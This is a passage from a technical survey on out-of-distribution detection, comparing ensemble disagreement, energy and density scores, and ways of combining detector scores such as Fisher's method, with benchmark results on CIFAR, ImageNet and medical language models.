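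Mutual information (MI), which measures disagreement between ensemble members, did worse than the entropy of a single network and took five times the computation. On iNaturalist, it accepted 90% of the OOD images as in-distribution. The ensemble's total entropy did better than a single network's entropy, but the average entropy of its members, which ignores disagreement, did about as well. So disagreement contributed little to the ensemble's success, and it made detection worse on iNaturalist.

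The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks. One network with the energy score had a lower mean FPR@95 than five networks with any entropy-based score. Averaging the energy score over the five networks lowered the mean FPR@95 by another 4.3 points. This combination therefore outperformed both of its parts, single-network energy and ensemble entropy.

On the similar ImageNet classes, all six scores accepted between 80% and 85% of OOD images, so nearly all of energy's advantage came from the easier sets. The order by AUROC reversed on the similar classes, with total entropy at 79.7%, MI at 77.9% and average energy at 77.6%.

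### Why disagreement is a poor detector

MI does badly partly for the same reason that average entropy does well. The networks' predictions on OOD images tend to have high entropy, which makes it hard for them to differ much. If the two networks in the earlier example instead predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), their top classes still differ, but MI falls from 0.37 to 0.02. With two classes, a high average entropy leaves almost no room for MI because total entropy cannot exceed log K.

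With 200 classes, the arithmetic allows average entropy and MI to both be high. This would happen if, for example, five networks each spread their probability evenly over a different 40 classes. But Xia and Bouganis found that MI was low on the OOD images with high average entropy. The failure is therefore something observed in trained networks, and the two-class arithmetic illustrates it without proving it.

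MI also has a smaller range than average entropy. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of ensemble members, which is 1.6 nats for five networks, while average entropy over 200 classes can reach 5.3 nats. Xia and Bouganis found that MI also varied much less in practice, which explains why total and average entropy gave such similar results.

Unfamiliar images mostly did not produce more disagreement than familiar images with the same average entropy, so MI added little that could help detect them. The texture images were the only exception. Their MI was slightly higher at a given average entropy, and total entropy outperformed average entropy on them.

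The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a trained ResNet classified them confidently. MI was the best score on this set. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were each confident about these images, which made it possible for them to disagree strongly. This resembles the image with predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so MI may help detect confident mistakes even though it is a poor general detector.

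### Ensembles as averaged detectors

Xia and Bouganis offer a simpler explanation than disagreement for why ensembles do better than single networks. A network with an uncertainty score and a threshold is already a detector that sorts images into ID and OOD. Five networks trained from different starting points give five detectors that make different mistakes. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of one network's mistake on a particular image, just as averaging class probabilities improves ordinary classification. The ensemble misclassified 16.3% of ID test images, compared with an average of 19.0% for its members.

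They support this with an inequality. Suppose a fixed linear rule converts member m's uncertainty about an image into a probability q_m for the correct answer, ID or OOD. Then

−log((1/M) Σ_m q_m) ≤ (1/M) Σ_m (−log q_m).

The left side is the loss of the averaged detector, and the right side is the average loss of its members. For example, if two members give an OOD image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being OOD, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The averaged detector gives a probability of 0.6, with a loss of 0.51.

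This guarantee is fairly weak. The ensemble may still do worse than its best member, and the inequality applies only to this loss, not to AUROC or FPR@95. The table is better evidence, because averaging improved detection with both entropy and energy, as the explanation predicts. Xia and Bouganis expect other scores that beat entropy to benefit similarly, though energy is the only one they tried.

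### Results on smaller images

In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues compared both uncertainty methods with dedicated detectors on CIFAR. The table gives AUROC as a percentage for near-OOD and far-OOD images, and the running time on CIFAR-100. The running times include training for MC dropout and the deep ensemble, but not for the other methods, which reuse an existing network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | Time (seconds) |
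|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 / 89.6 | 80.1 / 77.6 | 77 |
| MSP with a tuned temperature | 87.9 / 91.0 | 80.5 / 81.4 | 33 |
| Energy | 87.4 / 88.9 | 71.3 / 68.0 | 92 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.5 / 92.8 | 79.9 / 82.2 | 85 |
| MC dropout | 87.3 / 90.4 | 80.1 / 79.4 | 9,856 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.6 / 93.2 | 82.7 / 80.7 | 15,380 |

The ensemble beat MSP by about three points in all four comparisons. On CIFAR-10 it was level with nearest-neighbour distance, which needs only one network. On CIFAR-100 it had the best near-OOD result. It also raised classification accuracy there from 77.1% to 80.5%, which no detector applied to an already trained network can do. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. They did not test either uncertainty method on ImageNet.

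MC dropout gained much less, between 0 and 1.8 points over MSP. Dividing the logits by a tuned temperature gained more than MC dropout in every column without repeated passes, although the benchmark tuned the temperature using OOD validation images.

Galil and colleagues found much the same on ImageNet. For each classifier, they sorted unknown classes into eleven levels of difficulty by how confident the classifier was about them. MC dropout improved on MSP, mainly at the easier levels. But the procedure both repeats the prediction and replaces MSP with entropy, and the entropy of a single ordinary pass already improved on MSP in most cases. The 30 dropout passes improved only slightly on that single pass at most levels, though they helped or harmed a few networks considerably.

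### Which measure of disagreement

A more recent comparison seems at first to contradict the ImageNet result. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, published in December 2025, conclude that MI is the best uncertainty measure for OOD detection. They build a family of measures by choosing a loss function and asking how much of that loss a predictor could avoid if it knew which member was right. With the logarithmic loss, the answer is MI. With the Brier loss, it is the average squared distance between the members' probabilities and the ensemble's:

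(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k (p_m(k) − p̄(k))².

With the zero-one loss, which counts only whether the chosen class is correct, it is the probability a member loses by having to accept the ensemble's choice of class instead of its own:

(1/M) Σ_m [max_k p_m(k) − p_m(k̄)],

where k̄ is the ensemble's top class. If two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), MI is 0.06 and the Brier measure is 0.05, but the zero-one measure is zero because both networks choose the first class.

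For an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD, AUROC was 86.0% for MI, 85.2% for the Brier measure and 76.2% for the zero-one measure. MI also scored highest in all the paper's other tests, including those with MC dropout and a *Laplace approximation*, which draws variations of a trained network from a Gaussian distribution around its weights. The margin was sometimes very large. With MC dropout on an ImageNet classifier and house numbers as OOD, MI scored 96.9%, compared with 58.0% for the Brier measure and 85.7% for the zero-one measure.

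However, all three measure disagreement. Hofman and colleagues did not report OOD detection results for total entropy, average entropy or energy, the scores that beat MI in Xia and Bouganis's experiment. MI can be the best measure of disagreement even if disagreement is a poor basis for a detector. Hofman and colleagues also caution that MI's lead may depend on the kinds of shift in their benchmarks.

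*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis and Spadon, 2026) compares MI with the MSP of a single network, using ten small networks trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. On the other five classes, MI reached an AUROC of 66.6%, against 62.3% for MSP. On images of house numbers, MSP did better, with 72.3% against 67.2% for MI. MI is therefore not always worse than a single network's score, but here it took ten times the computation and did better on only one of the two test sets.

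### More training data

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a lack of epistemic uncertainty cannot show that an input is in-distribution. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which version of the classifier is right, and it shrinks as in-distribution data accumulate. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, they argue, only one version would remain plausible and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, even for a photograph of an aeroplane.

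One experiment used a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, made of a linear layer on top of fixed features from an ImageNet network. A Laplace approximation represented uncertainty about the layer's weights. As the number of training images grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single fixed set of weights.

This is a problem for methods that vary only the last layer, because enough data will normally determine the weights of a linear layer, and with them its output for every possible image. Deep networks are more flexible. Many settings of their weights can give the same answers for every cat and dog but different answers for an aeroplane, and more photographs of cats and dogs would not eliminate any of them. The experiment on a linear layer cannot show whether separately trained deep networks keep disagreeing about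 aeroplanes in practice. In that experiment, extra data removed the benefit of modelling uncertainty but did not make detection worse than with one ordinary network.

### Larger models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes a second way for epistemic uncertainty to shrink, which he calls epistemic uncertainty collapse. It is easiest to see when each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble. If two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) for an image and two others predict (0.1, 0.9), MI across the four is 0.37. If the same networks are grouped into two pairs, with one of each kind in each pair, the average prediction of both pairs is (0.5, 0.5), so MI between the pairs is zero.

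The disagreement still exists, but only inside the pairs. In general,

MI across all networks = MI between groups + average MI within groups.

As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the same prediction, so the first term on the right goes to zero.

Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, divided into groups of 1 to 12. Larger groups gave lower MI on images of house numbers, and AUROC declined slowly. Kirsch considers the decline modest but large enough to separate leading methods from simple baselines. Part of the decline may come from the number of groups, which fell from 24 to 2 as the groups grew, because MI cannot exceed the logarithm of that number. In a toy regression problem, Kirsch kept the number of groups at ten and increased their size from 1 to 64 networks. Uncertainty still shrank, even far from the training points.

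Kirsch suggests, more speculatively, that a single wide network already averages over many different sub-networks inside it, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. Consistent with this, when he trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits, MI fell as the networks became wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

Yet detection of the clothing slightly improved. AUROC depends only on how the inputs rank, so MI can shrink for every image without lowering it. AUROC falls only if the drop in MI brings familiar and unfamiliar images closer together in the ranking. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath, who studied the same effect in 2024, found a marked loss of OOD detection for such networks on CIFAR-10 but none on handwritten digits. A collapse in MI after enlarging the model is therefore a reason to retest the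 detector, but does not by itself show that the detector has failed.

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by extracting ten sub-networks from one wide digit classifier. He chose them to differ as much as possible while still classifying the training digits well. Their MI was close to that of ten separately trained wide networks, which fits the hypothesis, though Kirsch says this does not prove it. However, the entropy of the extracted ensemble detected clothing less well than the entropy of the original network.

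### The cost and how to reduce it

A deep ensemble with M members needs M training runs, M sets of stored weights and M forward passes per image. MC dropout trains only one network but needs many passes per image. Galil and colleagues used 30, and Hofman and colleagues used 20. The repeated passes add little computation if dropout acts only just before the final layer, as in Hofman and colleagues' experiments, because the features stay the same and only dropout and the final layer have to run again.

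Running the extra networks only when they could change the decision also saves computation. In Xia and Bouganis (2023), *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, one network scores every image, and a second runs only on images whose scores fall within a window around the threshold. The window covers 10% of ID validation images on each side, so the second network runs on about a fifth of ID images.

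For a ResNet-50, the cascade needed an average of 4.9 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with 4.1 billion for one network and 8.2 billion for two. It was also tested on a related task, rejecting images that the classifier might get wrong. With errors limited to 5% of accepted images, one network could accept 54.2% of images, the full two-member ensemble 57.5% and the cascade 57.0%. The cascade kept most of the ensemble's gain while using about 20% more computation than a single network.

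OOD detection is harder to speed up in this way. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images lies in the lower tail of their confidence scores, where OOD images are common, so many more than a fifth of the OOD images may need the second network. Xia and Bouganis corrected this by setting the window from the scores of the mixed ID and OOD images, which requires no labels. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, the adjusted cascades matched or outperformed single networks of similar cost in all their tests. But a cascade is tuned to one threshold, and images far from it keep the first network's score. AUROC covers all thresholds, so it is not a suitable measure of a cascade's performance.

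The same experiments compared ensembles with larger networks, the obvious alternative use of extra computation. Ensembles of two reliably lowered the share of accepted OOD images, but larger networks sometimes did not.

Other methods share weights between ensemble members. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), a software library for uncertainty methods, includes several of these, such as BatchEnsemble, MIMO and Packed-Ensembles. Sharing weights does not always reduce computation. When Xia and Bouganis tested a four-member Packed-Ensemble based on ResNet-50, it used 9.3 billion operations, more than two full networks would use, and accepted slightly fewer images than one ordinary network at the same 5% error limit. They suggest that a ResNet-50 has little spare capacity to divide between members on a task as large as ImageNet.

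An ensemble takes the least compute when its members share everything except the last layer. Gillis and Spadon put 32 small classifiers on top of one network's features, so a single pass through the network serves them all. These classifiers tend to become nearly identical, which removes the disagreement between them. To prevent this, Gillis and Spadon added a training penalty on correlations between the classifiers' internal activations.

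On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the MI of the resulting ensemble reached an AUROC of 85.8% on near-OOD images and 91.2% on far-OOD images. The MSP of the same network scored 85.9% and 90.9%, and nearest-neighbour distance scored 88.7% and 93.4%. At the 95% threshold, MI accepted 66.3% of near-OOD images, compared with 53.1% for MSP. The penalty mainly improved the calibration of the class probabilities.

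Their experiments also show that more disagreement does not necessarily improve detection. On the ResNet-18, raising the penalty to eight times its best strength made the classifiers even more diverse, but AUROC fell to 76.5% and 83.3%. On the small network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, the penalty raised the variance between ten classifiers' predictions on ID images more than a hundredfold, to almost half that of a deep ensemble. But AUROC on the other five classes was only 59.1%, compared with 64.4% for an ensemble that only kept the classifiers' weights different.

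## Ways of combining scores, and what they gain

An ensemble's disagreement rarely detects OOD inputs better than a good score from a single network, but it could still help when combined with that score, as could any other weaker score. A successful combination needs scores that err on different inputs and a merging rule that keeps the weaker score from outweighing the stronger one. A simple model shows how these two conditions interact.

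### When a second score helps

Suppose that two confidence scores follow bell curves, with the same spread for ID and OOD inputs. Let d₁ and d₂ be the gaps between the ID and OOD averages, measured in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between the two scores within each group. The correlation is high when both scores tend to misjudge the same inputs. If a user standardises the scores and adds them, the gap for the sum is

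d = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + ρ)).

A gap of 1.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 86%, and a gap of 1 to 76%. If two such scores are uncorrelated, their sum reaches 89%. If their correlation is 0.5, the sum reaches only 85%, slightly less than the better score achieves alone. In general, the sum beats the better score only if

d₂ / d₁ > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1.

The second score needs a gap at least 41% as large as the first score's if the two are uncorrelated, 73% as large if their correlation is 0.5, and 95% as large if it is 0.9.

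Unequal weights can prevent the loss. The best possible weights give

d² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)² / (1 − ρ²),

which is never below d₁². In the example with a correlation of 0.5, however, they raise AUROC by less than half a point over the better score. They also depend on d₁ and d₂, so a user needs OOD examples to find them.

### Adding normalised scores

Li and colleagues tested the simplest combination, Hybrid-Add, which normalises MSP and the Mahalanobis score and adds them. The sum did better than either score alone on texture images for some ImageNet networks, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The researchers conclude that feature-based and logit-based scores do not always fail on different images.

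The experiment supports this only weakly, because an equal-weight sum can do worse than the better score alone even when the two scores make errors on different images. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) measured both scores for a ResNet-50 on eight OOD sets. Average AUROC was 83.5% for MSP and 69.6% for Mahalanobis distance. Given this gap, the inequality above implies that an equal-weight sum would help only if the correlation between the scores were below about 0.16. A sum may therefore fail because equal weighting is a poor rule for combining the scores. Li and colleagues also argue that no score can recover a distinction missing from the features, and this argument holds for any combination rule.

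Virtual-logit Matching (ViM), which Haoqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, joins features and logits more closely. It takes the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. It then scales the length of this residual to the size of a typical top logit and treats the result as the logit of an extra class. A large residual or low ordinary logits will lower the confidence score.

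ViM's success varies with the network and the test set. For the ResNet-50, Dadalto and colleagues found an average AUROC of 84.3% for ViM, against 85.0% for energy alone. ViM beat both energy and Mahalanobis distance on three of the eight test sets. Its largest gain was on textures, where it reached 97.5%, against 88.4% for each of the other two. But nearest-neighbour distance, which ignores the logits, reached 97.6% there, so the features probably account for most of that gain. For a large vision transformer, ViT-L/16, ViM averaged 96.6%, between energy at 95.6% and Mahalanobis distance at 96.8%.

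Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet-OOD. ViM improved on Mahalanobis distance for ResNets, but for vision transformers it barely helped or did worse. In every case, ViM did worse than a Mahalanobis score restricted to feature directions they chose using the OOD images. The residual reduces the influence of irrelevant directions, but ViM must identify those directions from ID data alone.

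### Density first, entropy second

A sum assumes that each score means the same thing for every input. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, argue that softmax entropy is meaningful only for familiar inputs, and therefore use the two scores in order. After training a classifier, they fit one Gaussian to the features of each class. The density of an image's features z is

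q(z) = Σ_y q(y) q(z | y),

where q(y) is the share of training images in class y and q(z | y) is that class's Gaussian. This differs from the usual Mahalanobis score in giving every class its own covariance and in adding up the classes instead of taking the nearest.

If the density is low, the system treats the image as unfamiliar and ignores the class probabilities. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the class is clear or ambiguous. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a photo of an aeroplane should have low density, while a photo of a cat beside a dog should have high density and high entropy.

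The earlier ensemble example shows the reason for this order. Two networks made confident but conflicting predictions for one image, and both were undecided about another. Each network had lower entropy for the first image, so a user with only one network would judge that image safer, even though the disagreement suggests it is the unfamiliar one. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two images have about the same total entropy and one has clearly higher mutual information, at least one network in the ensemble gives that image the lower entropy. Adding a single network's entropy to its density score could therefore cancel a correct warning from the density score.

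They also prove that a single Gaussian mixture with one component per class generally cannot give both the best density estimate and the best class probabilities. So their method uses the Gaussians only for density and keeps the softmax layer for class probabilities. A user can then recalibrate the softmax with a temperature without affecting the detector.

The density is useful only if the network keeps unfamiliar images away from familiar ones in feature space. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore want distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

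K_L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The lower bound prevents different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. Two techniques together encourage both bounds: residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, and spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input.

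One experiment compared softmax entropy with density on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, with pictures of clothing as the OOD images. Softmax entropy separated ambiguous digits from clear ones, but its values for clothing ranged from low to high. With a spectrally normalised ResNet-18, density separated clothing from digits but not ambiguous digits from clear ones, so the two scores did measure different things. With VGG-16 and LeNet, two older architectures without residual connections, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped.

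However, the paper's OOD detection results come from density alone. The table gives AUROC percentages for a CIFAR-10 network, averaged over 25 runs. The ensemble has five members.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Feature density, one network | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Total entropy, ensemble | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
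| MI, ensemble | 97.2 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

One network's density roughly matched an ensemble that needs five times as much compute, although the ensemble classified CIFAR-10 images slightly more accurately. Which does better depends on the architecture. On ImageNet-O, the density of a ResNet-50 reached 59.4%, compared with 55.5% for the MI of an ensemble of three. With VGG-16, the ensemble did better, reaching 56.6% compared with 51.7% for the density.

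The entropy identifies which accepted images have an uncertain label, but AUROC for OOD detection does not measure this. Standard benchmarks also contain few ambiguous images. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that total entropy works well as an OOD score on such curated data, because little besides unfamiliarity raises it. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty should help more on data with more ambiguous images.

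One of their experiments in active learning, where a model chooses which images people should label next, supports this. The pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. The classifier reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images when it chose them by density, but peaked at about 50% when it chose by softmax entropy. Ambiguous digits have high entropy, but training on them improves the classifier little.

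*Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) combines the two kinds of uncertainty in one model. One component makes the model less certain as inputs move away from the training data. A second component models label noise that varies from input to input, to keep the class probabilities well calibrated on ID data. The paper reports good performance on both ID and OOD data. Such a design could address a problem that Mukhoti and colleagues describe in DUQ, an earlier distance-based method. DUQ gives an ambiguous image much the same uncertainty as an unfamiliar one, because the ambiguous image lies between two class centres and seems far from both.

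### Rejecting an input for either kind of uncertainty

Another approach is to reject an input if either kind of uncertainty is high. *Are All Outliers Alike?* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the case for this with points in a plane. The two training classes form interlocking half-moons, and there are three clusters of outliers: one far from all the training data, one outside both classes but within the overall spread of the data, and one near the boundary between the classes.

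With each detector set to accept 95% of ID points, Mahalanobis distance from the training data as a whole caught 39.1% of outliers, all in the far cluster. MSP caught 60.9% and missed the far cluster. Reconstruction error, which measures how poorly the main directions of variation in each class reproduce a point, caught 80.9% and missed the boundary cluster. Checking whether a point's nearest neighbours had the same label caught 15.0%.

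Kaur and colleagues then added the detectors one at a time. The neighbour check and Mahalanobis distance together caught 54.1% of the outliers, exactly the sum of their separate results, which suggests they caught different points. Adding reconstruction error raised the figure to 95.9%, and adding MSP raised it to 99.5%. The full combination caught 18.6 percentage points more than the best single detector, although the outliers in this example seem designed so that each detector would miss some.

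*Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses the same half-moons and shows how a combination can fail to use this advantage. It pairs MSP with Mahalanobis distance, and the pair caught 62.7% of the outliers, barely more than MSP alone. If MSP missed only the far cluster and Mahalanobis distance caught it, the pair could in principle have caught nearly every outlier.

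The second paper states its rule as rejecting x if

H(p) > δ_a or max over classes c of q_c(x) < δ_e,

where H(p) is the softmax entropy, q_c is the estimated density of class c, and the δs are thresholds. For the experiments, however, it replaces this rule with a weighted sum. A sum allows a high density to offset a high entropy, whereas the "or" rule does not. The "or" rule has its own cost, since each part adds false alarms.

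Kaur and colleagues combined Mahalanobis distance, ODIN, reconstruction error and a nearest-neighbour measure, using logistic regression to learn the weights from a small sample of ID and OOD images. For a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the OOD data, FPR@95 was 9.1% for the combination and 15.9% for its best single component, the nearest-neighbour measure. Reconstruction error alone accepted 97.5% of the house numbers, but including it did not visibly harm the combination, because the regression could give it little weight.

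Users often have no OOD examples from which to learn weights, so Kaur and colleagues also tried learning them from ID images altered with a simple adversarial attack. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, FPR@95 was 14.1% for the combination and 27.1% for Mahalanobis distance alone. But for a classifier of house numbers, Mahalanobis distance alone did better on all three OOD sets. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, for example, its FPR@95 was 3.0%, compared with 5.1% for the combination. *Are All Outliers Alike?*, which reports the same results, explains that this version of Mahalanobis distance used several layers and altered the input, as in Lee and colleagues' full method. The combination did not alter its inputs, so the Mahalanobis distance tested alone was not exactly the one used in the combination.

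Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023), in *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, combine detector scores with a small neural network. They argue that users cannot know in advance which detector to choose. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, they compared MSP, Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of training points around an image with the density around its neighbours. With a ResNet, LOF had the highest AUROC on house numbers and MSP had the highest on CIFAR-100. With a wider ResNet, Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC on both.

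They computed the three scores from five versions of the features and merged the resulting 15 scores. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the merged score beat the single detectors in every test, by about four points over the next best. But they trained the merging network on a sample of the same OOD dataset that supplied the test images, so it is more like Li and colleagues' oracle than a detector for unknown inputs. The results show that the 15 scores together contain useful information, but not that a user without OOD examples could extract it.

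### Merging p-values

A *p-value* puts every score on the same scale without any OOD examples. Dadalto and colleagues set aside some ID images and define, for each score s_i,

p_i(x) = share of these ID images that score no higher than s_i(x).

*Quantile normalisation* converts each score to a p-value, the fraction of ID images that look at least as suspicious. A p-value of 0.04 means that only 4% do. On ID data, the converted values of every score are distributed evenly between 0 and 1. Standardising a score corrects only its average and spread, so a lopsided distribution remains lopsided.

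Fisher's method then merges k p-values into

F = −2 Σ_i ln p_i.

F is large when the p-values are small, so −F serves as the confidence score. If the p-values are independent, F follows a known distribution on ID inputs, the chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, give the resulting combined p-value in a convenient form. With t for the product of the p-values, it is

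p = t × Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} (−ln t)^i / i!,

which for two p-values is t(1 − ln t).

Suppose two independent scores give an image p-values of 0.04 and 0.20. Their product is 0.008, and the combined p-value is 0.008 × (1 − ln 0.008), or about 0.047. This is still just below a 5% threshold, but it is slightly weaker evidence than the first score alone, because the second score's p-value was not small.

If the second score is a copy of the first, both p-values are 0.04 and the formula gives 0.012, even though the copy added no information. A threshold of 0.05 on this combined p-value would reject about 9.3% of ID inputs instead of 5%. Real detection scores are rarely exact copies, but they are usually correlated on ID images, which causes a milder version of this problem.

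Dadalto and colleagues correct for it with a method that Morton Brown proposed in 1975. They measure the mean E and variance V of F on ID data, and treat F as a chi-squared variable with k′ degrees of freedom multiplied by c, where

c = V / (2E) and k′ = 2E² / V.

For the duplicated score, E is 4 and V is 16, so c and k′ are both 2, and the corrected p-value is 0.04, as it should be.

The correction fixes the threshold but does not change the ranking of inputs, so AUROC stays the same. If several scores measure nearly the same thing, F still counts that evidence several times. The 14 scores in Dadalto and colleagues' main experiment include MSP, energy, ODIN and others computed largely from the logits, so the logits have considerable weight even after the correction.

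*CODiT* uses Fisher's method to detect unusual video clips and other time series. It applies several randomly chosen changes to a clip, such as reversing or shuffling the frames, and gets a p-value for each. A clip that looks odd under one change may look odd under others too, so the p-values may be dependent across clips even if the changes are chosen independently.

### What fourteen scores achieved

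For the ResNet-50, Fisher's method reached an average AUROC of 89.8% over the eight OOD sets. The best single score, MaxCos, which is based on the angles between feature vectors, reached 88.4%. The plain mean of the standardised scores also beat MaxCos, at 89.3%. The mean of the p-values reached the same figure, so quantile normalisation did not improve on the plain mean. Dadalto and colleagues describe simple ways of combining the scores as inadequate, although Fisher's method was only half a point better than either mean.

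The merging rule mattered more when it used only the largest or smallest of the 14 p-values. Using the largest gave 86.5%. An image is then flagged only if all 14 p-values are small, so one poor detector can prevent it from being flagged. Using the smallest gave 88.5%, because a small p-value from any one detector was enough to flag the image. Fisher's method gives small p-values more influence but still uses the others.

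Dadalto and colleagues also tried every possible subset of the scores. The best group of four reached 91.4%. It included GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients, which reached only 82.6% alone, second to last of the 14. On SSB-hard, the best group of four reached 79.7%, compared with 75.8% for all 14 scores. That group also included GradNorm, whose AUROC on this set was only 63.3%. GradNorm's inclusion ahead of stronger scores is good evidence that its errors differ from theirs.

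A user could not have chosen these groups in advance, because finding them required labelled test images. The best group also depended on the test set. The best four scores for SSB-easy, whose classes are far from ImageNet's, included none of the best four for SSB-hard.

### Dropout p-values in language models

Other merging rules are valid regardless of how the p-values depend on one another. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) compares several. One doubles the arithmetic mean, another multiplies the geometric mean by e (about 2.72), and the Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of p-values. For 0.04 and 0.20, these give 0.24, 0.24 and 0.08. None would reject the image at a 5% threshold, although Fisher's method would. Guarding against unknown dependence therefore makes the detector less likely to reject an image.

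Gupta and colleagues use these rules to detect questions outside a specialised language model's field. They tested EYE-LLaMA, a model for eye medicine, and MentaLLaMA, a model for mental health. For each question, their method switches off the most active units in one layer, five at a time, until a second language model judges that the meaning of the answer has changed. Answers to unfamiliar questions should change sooner. Unlike MC dropout, this method measures how much dropout is needed to change an answer.

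Comparing the result with those for familiar questions gives a p-value. The method repeats this at an early, a middle and a late layer, then merges the three p-values. The table gives AUROC percentages on questions about COVID-19 and on medical exam questions.

| Score | EYE-LLaMA, COVID / exam | MentaLLaMA, COVID / exam |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 77 / 83 | 93 / 94 |
| Middle layer | 61 / 79 | 78 / 78 |
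| Late layer | 56 / 68 | 74 / 73 |
| Merged, arithmetic mean | 83 / 91 | 95 / 96 |
| Merged, Bonferroni | 67 / 79 | 93 / 93 |

The arithmetic mean of the p-values beat the best layer in all four tests, by two to eight points, while the Bonferroni rule never beat it using the same p-values. The Bonferroni rule did worse because it relies only on the smallest p-value, which may belong to one of the weaker layers. The constants in the two rules cannot explain the difference, since multiplying every score by the same number leaves AUROC unchanged.

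The size of the gain is hard to interpret, however. Converting a score into a p-value preserves its ranking apart from ties, so it should hardly affect AUROC. Yet for EYE-LLaMA on the COVID questions, the early layer's raw score reached only 53%, against 77% for its p-value. The two must differ in some other way, perhaps in the handling of answers that never changed. In EYE-LLaMA, the answers to 9% of calibration questions never changed at the early layer, and 44% at the late layer, and the method cannot compute a p-value in these cases. Only 3% of questions lacked a p-value at all three layers, so part of the gain from merging may come from filling these gaps.

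### Gains over the average part and over the best part

The next table compares the AUROC, in percent, of several combinations with the average and the best AUROC of their parts. The DenseNet in the table is a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Combination | Test | Average part | Best part | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method, 14 scores | ResNet-50, eight sets | 83.7 | 88.4 | 89.8 |
| Fisher's method, 14 scores | ViT-L/16, eight sets | 93.5 | 96.8 | 96.1 |
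| Learned weights, 4 scores | DenseNet, house numbers | 85.5 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| Learned weights, 4 scores | DenseNet, LSUN | 82.8 | 94.4 | 97.1 |
| Mean p-value, 3 layers | EYE-LLaMA, exam questions | 76.7 | 83 | 91 |
| Mean p-value, 3 layers | MentaLLaMA, exam questions | 81.7 | 94 | 96 |

Every combination beat the average performance of its component scores, usually by a wide margin, but this is easy when some of those scores perform badly. The gains over the best component score are smaller, and in one case the combination did worse. The learned weights also used OOD examples, and the language-model results combine the same measurement at three depths. The fairest test of combining different scores is therefore the one with 14 scores, where Fisher's method beat the best single score by 1.4 points on one network and fell 0.7 points below it on the other.

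But a user does not know in advance which score will be best. Mahalanobis distance was the worst of the 14 scores on the ResNet-50 and the best on the ViT-L/16. Averaged over the two networks, the best single score reached about 91.7%, and Fisher's method about 93%. Fisher's method gained more from avoiding bad choices than from beating the best score on every test. On the ResNet-50, it beat all the single scores on four of the eight sets and fell short of the best on the other four. On scenes from Places, it reached 93.1%, compared with 95.8% for ReAct, a score that caps unusually large activations.

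All 14 scores come from a single network, without ensembles or MC dropout, so Li and colleagues' objection about missing features applies to their combination. Separately trained networks may learn different features, so an ensemble could supply some of the missing information. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, energy averaged over five networks beat both single-network energy and the ensemble's entropy. That result is consistent with this explanation, but the method involves no feature-based detector.

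Mukhoti and colleagues compared feature density with ensembles but did not combine them. Density did better on Tiny ImageNet and the ensemble's total entropy did better on CIFAR-100, each by about a point. This shows that their relative strength varies across datasets. A combination can help only if the two err on different images within a dataset, which the comparison does not show. A direct test would merge density with the ensemble's entropy or MI, using a rule fixed in advance. As a control, it should also average density alone over the same networks, to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of adding a second kind of score.

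## Combining scores when wrong answers must be rejected too

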